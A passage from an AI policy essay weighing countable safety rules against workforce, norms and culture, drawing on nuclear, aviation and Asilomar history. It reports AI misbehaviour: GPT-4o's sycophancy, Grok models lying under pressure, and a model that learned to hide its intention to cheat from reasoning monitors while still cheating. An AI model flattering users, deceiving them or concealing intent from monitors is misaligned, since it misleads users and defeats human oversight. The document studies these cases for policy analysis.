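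Much of the disagreement may be about which problems are hidden, and for how long. One commenter suggested that many safety researchers think their own problems are still obscure to executives, and expect other problems to become obvious as models improve. Wei Dai is less hopeful that they will, especially the philosophical ones. If the hidden problem in the first example became visible in the third year, the leaders would wait for a solution to that too, and the extra work would do no harm.

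### Reassurance from a passed test

Wei Dai's argument suggests that a countable rule could do harm even if it took no money or staff from other work, because an official or executive who would have hesitated over a model may stop hesitating once the model satisfies the rule. He makes a similar criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. He thinks it focuses too much on the danger that such a system would take over. If somebody solved that problem, he argues, the public would see no reason to hold back, even though other problems would remain.

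The GPT-4o update is the clearest case of a company setting aside its doubts because of good numbers. OpenAI's pre-launch tests looked good, and the few users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user trials over the expert testers (Willison, 2025). These numbers measured usefulness and popularity more than danger, and no law required them. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on testers' impressions even when the numbers look good, so a company can keep its measurements and still give them less weight.

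In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model and could not take them back afterwards. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and they reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model below the company's "High" level of dangerous capability. They write that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the testing and agreed that the model had not reached that level.

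Passing a test did help to justify this release, but the test was demanding, and the people who ran it were trying to make the model dangerous. Defenders of thresholds want this kind of screening. The result would be falsely reassuring only if leaders took it as evidence about dangers the test didn't cover, such as hidden flaws in the model's goals.

xAI's limit was much less demanding. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) said that it would release a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, and if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers compare what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when they ask neutrally, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) counts a lie when the model knowingly makes a false statement that it means people to believe.

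Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43% on the MASK test. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports rates of 49% and 46% for two versions of its successor, Grok 4.1. The newer model was less honest but still met xAI's limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that another xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9%, and that the company gave reasons and released it anyway. The post also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe from a model with the wrong goals.

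In December 2025, xAI kept both limits in a new framework that it said complied with California's law on frontier models (xAI, 2025). The law lets large developers choose their own thresholds, and under the honesty limit xAI chose, a model could lie under pressure 49% of the time and still comply.

None of these companies cited a compute threshold as evidence that a model was safe. Staying below 10^26 operations exempts a developer from some duties but doesn't certify anything, so it should reassure people less than a passed test does.

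By June 2026 xAI had removed both numbers. It still requires evaluations before release, but it now bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. Leaders who judge well could take account of warnings that no test measures, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o. But outsiders, who could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken the old rule, will find it much harder to tell whether xAI has broken the new one.

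## What workforce, norms and research culture can achieve

A company that relies on judgement instead of a fixed limit to decide whether to release a model needs staff who notice problems and managers who act on them. Critics of policy based on what can be counted want governments to encourage this behaviour, but their argument fails if nobody knows how to do this. American nuclear operators, pilots and geneticists have tried something similar, and their attempts are old enough to assess.

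### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. That December the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They had a selfish reason, since another accident at any plant might have closed them all. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive who told his colleagues that each was "a hostage of every other licensee".

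The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to close a plant. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered whether oil companies should copy the model, describes how INPO influences plant operators. About 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, spend two weeks at each site and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and shows them every site's grade. Anyone whose site got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges badly graded sites more.

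From 1984, inspectors found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep on duty. The company did too little about them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel that condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

At first INPO sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, read dozens of these reports and found that they were tactful to the point of evasion because chief executives worried about who might see them. INPO now gives each report only to the plant's owner, so its inspectors write more frankly.

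Unplanned automatic shutdowns at nuclear plants fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). A statistical study by Paul David and co-authors, cited by Taylor and Wolak, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell most at the plants where it had been highest. Peer pressure on the worst performers should produce this pattern, but they also had the most room to improve.

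Utilities also merged, state regulators began rewarding plants for producing more electricity, and wholesale markets made every hour of operation more valuable. These changes came mostly in the late 1980s or after, so they can't explain the early gains, but tougher government regulation can. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that ending the industry's comfortable relationship with its regulators made plants safer, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protesters who learned enough engineering to diagnose each plant's faults. According to the National Academies, the NRC was also considering stricter rules on utility management while the industry was organising INPO.

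INPO probably achieved a good deal, but it was backed by a regulator that could close plants. It also missed problems. In 2002, after INPO had been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for two decades, workers there found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

AI shares some of these conditions. A few companies build the most capable models, and governments struggle to match their expertise. But utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and could share their methods freely, whereas AI companies compete and guard theirs. The oil spill commission raised the same concern about oil companies, and added that cooperating on safety might expose them to antitrust claims. AI developers have no mutual insurer that reads inspection reports, and the break-in at Hugging Face did not put any of them out of business. The closest equivalent to an INPO inspection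 came in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily tested each other's models and published the results, though nobody graded the companies.

An AI version would also cost a lot. INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, according to NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which INPO helped to write. That is eleven times what Congress allowed the American AI testing institute in 2024. INPO has about 375 staff, and it expected utilities to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

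### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its pilots and a controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but it had no way of passing the warning to other airlines.

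The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but few people used it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that pilots didn't trust the agency because it could punish them and they believed it had manipulated an earlier study of near-collisions. In April 1976 the FAA therefore handed the work to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA's staff removed names from the reports, usually aiming to do so within 72 hours. The FAA agreed not to discipline anyone over an incident reported within five days, unless it involved an accident, a crime or recklessness. The designers had expected 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000.

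The immunity made the rules harder to enforce. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324. One airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond tried to abolish the immunity in 1979, but pilots, controllers and members of Congress objected. They settled on a narrower version that protected only the person who filed the report, and only if the FAA hadn't already caught that person breaking a rule.

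The system promises confidentiality, and its director told the NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that it had received a million reports without once revealing who had filed one. She also said the reports had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during the critical parts of a flight.

It is much harder to say how many lives the reports have saved. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, but it attributes this to a later joint programme with the airlines, along with new aircraft and regulations. Oster, Strong and Zorn also list better aircraft and avionics among many causes of safer flying. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) points out that fatal accidents are too rare to show quickly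 whether a new programme works. Bond's regional directors claimed that the reports had told them nothing significant they didn't already know, although one report had led an airport to resurface a dangerously slippery runway.

Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the board had examined seven years of flight-tracking data. It found that aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport had come within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. FAA rules required a yearly review of the routes, but the agency could not produce records of any such review.

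One of the board's staff said the FAA had examined close encounters one at a time, asking whether somebody had broken a rule, and so had missed the pattern. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, a news report on the board's findings, also quotes her as saying that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The close encounters at Reagan National were easy to count, and computers had counted them for years, but the FAA lacked people willing to look at the total and change the route.

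A confidential reporting system for AI would need a different incentive from aviation's. Pilots file reports partly because doing so can protect their licences. AI engineers have no licences and are more likely to fear their employer than the government, so immunity from official punishment offers them little. A government could instead reduce companies' fines for incidents they report promptly. The system would still need somebody outside both the companies and the regulator to receive the reports, as NASA does for aviation.

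### Geneticists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, publicly asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, they all did. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most work resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger.

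The scientists turned a shared worry into something countable. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Each university had to set up a committee to check its own experiments, and could lose its NIH grants if it broke the guidelines.

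Most scientists complied, but not all. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and lost research grants as a result.

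No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research, but that is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because the experiments were probably safer than people had feared. The NIH relaxed the rules repeatedly from 1978 as evidence of this accumulated. Asilomar is better evidence that researchers can stop briefly, agree on precautions and mostly keep to them. It also helped to prevent legislation, which the scientists did not want. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none, so it remains unclear whether a law would have worked better.

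Berg's colleagues had advantages that AI researchers lack. One public agency paid for much of their work, few companies were involved, and the pause lasted only months. In 2017 AI researchers also met at Asilomar and agreed on a set of principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Leaders of several AI companies signed the principles, but no funder could withdraw a grant from a company that ignored them.

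### The AI safety workforce

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research. These estimates depend on which organisations one counts. Published research has grown even faster. The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 101 papers on AI safety in 2023 (1.5% of all accepted papers) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). These counts are approximate because a language model classified the papers by title and abstract.

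Training seems to help. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, led 48 of the safety papers accepted since 2019, more than any other organisation in the count, though some of its fellows would no doubt have entered the field anyway. The growth is also uneven. Nearly half the papers are about interpreting what happens inside models or training them to behave well, while only nine are about control, keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to.

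Governments have done less to bring in researchers, and some have made it harder. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. A large AI company can afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a small charity that tests the company's models probably can't. In June 2025 Britain had announced a £54 million fund to attract foreign researchers in all sciences. No one seems to have measured how either decision affected the number of people working on AI safety.

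### Employees who speak up

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public.

Legislators have since given them some of what they wanted. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it. But the law's main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which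 mostly protects reports of lawbreaking. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

It is too early to say whether these laws work. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on reports every year from 2027. Pilots' experience suggests that who receives the reports will matter as much as how the law is worded.

### Norms that held and norms that broke

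Many recent models reason in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people and monitoring software check the reasoning for signs of cheating. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing down an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often cheated anyway. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere jointly urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

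OpenAI followed this advice with gpt-oss a month later, saying that it had put no direct pressure on the model's reasoning during training. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally broken the norm. An error had exposed Mythos's reasoning to the training system in about 8% of training episodes, so the system could have rewarded or penalised that reasoning. Anthropic evidently accepted the norm, since it reported the breach itself, but this had not prevented the error. An outsider would have had almost no chance of finding it.

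Norms about publishing safety information are easier to check, and companies have broken them openly. Google published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a public commitment. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Other companies kept publishing theirs, so the norm weakened but did not collapse.

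Public ratings are meant to discourage such lapses. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta got Ds. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep much more capable systems under control. The index resembles INPO's grades, but its graders rely on public documents and companies' own answers, and insurers don't charge companies more for low grades.

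### Putting numbers on culture

If people could measure skills and norms well, governments could reward them directly. Several measures exist, and each captures something.

| Measure | What it captures | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Whether people feel able to raise problems | Tell staff that low scores will hurt their team |
| Incident database | Failures that somebody noticed and reported | Discourage reports, or file trivial ones for protection |
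| Share of staff or compute for safety | What a company says it spends | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
| Published rating | Policies and documents | Improve the documents and leave the practice alone |
| Inspectors' grade | What experienced visitors can see | Prepare for the visit, or press inspectors to be kind |

Stephanie Morrow and co-authors (2014) compared staff survey results from most American nuclear plants with the plants' records, and found that plants with better safety-culture scores tended to have better safety performance at around the same time. This doesn't show that culture caused the performance, since staff may simply be happier with a plant that is running well.

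Incident counts are hard to interpret, whether they rise or fall. The AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on news stories, recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024. AI systems may have caused more harm, but more people were also using them and more journalists were writing about them. If a regulator punished companies for high counts, managers would soon underreport incidents, as managers at the FAA did.

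Outsiders usually can't check what share of its resources an AI company spends on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received close to that amount. Even an accurate figure is weak evidence of whether managers listen to safety staff.

The nuclear industry found that a measure's usefulness depends on who uses it. From 1980, utilities agreed on indicators of plant performance so that managers could track their own plants' progress and learn from better ones. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began using the same indicators to compare and pressure plants, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations objected. The institute had an obvious interest in keeping the regulator at a distance, but Campbell's law gives its objection some force.

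### Do countable rules crowd out the rest?

The critics' fourth premise holds only if chip limits and compute thresholds compete with these other efforts for money, staff or attention.

There is little sign that chip export controls and AI safety research compete for money. Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the chip rules, about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025, even as the number of rules grew. Any extra work on chips therefore mostly displaced the bureau's other export work. Much of the outside funding for AI safety research comes from philanthropists, who don't fund customs inspections.

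The evidence on staffing gives the critics mixed support at best. Safety research grew quickly while governments were adopting chip limits and thresholds. It might have grown faster without them, since some capable people who now study chip smuggling could have studied something else. But nobody has counted those people or asked what they would have done instead.

Legislation has often combined the two kinds of lever. President Biden's 2023 order set a compute threshold and told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists and recruit them into government. Agencies had hired more than 200 by mid-2024. Both mandates ended when the order was revoked. California's law includes both a threshold and whistleblower protections. It also made a norm binding by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, as 16 companies had promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

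Thresholds also create demand for experts. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Somebody has to train those auditors, because if too few people can do the work well, companies may hire anyone willing to sign the forms, and the rule will then produce paperwork without building expertise.

No published study appears to have tested whether legislators lose interest in other measures after they enact a threshold. A study could start by comparing California, New York and Illinois with similar states, but three states are too few to prove much, and legislators who pass one AI law were probably more interested in the subject to begin with.

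Countable rules can also hinder safety work without taking anyone's budget. According to the NRC's report, INPO has had to share fewer of its safety documents with nuclear operators abroad because of increasingly complex American export controls. Those controls restrict know-how, the kind of export that Bucy's task force most wanted to restrict. AI safety could suffer in the same way if governments extend their controls from chips to technical knowledge, because a method for finding dangerous abilities in a model may also be a guide to producing them. Legislators could reduce the harm by explicitly exempting safety information, as President Reagan's directive did for fundamental research.
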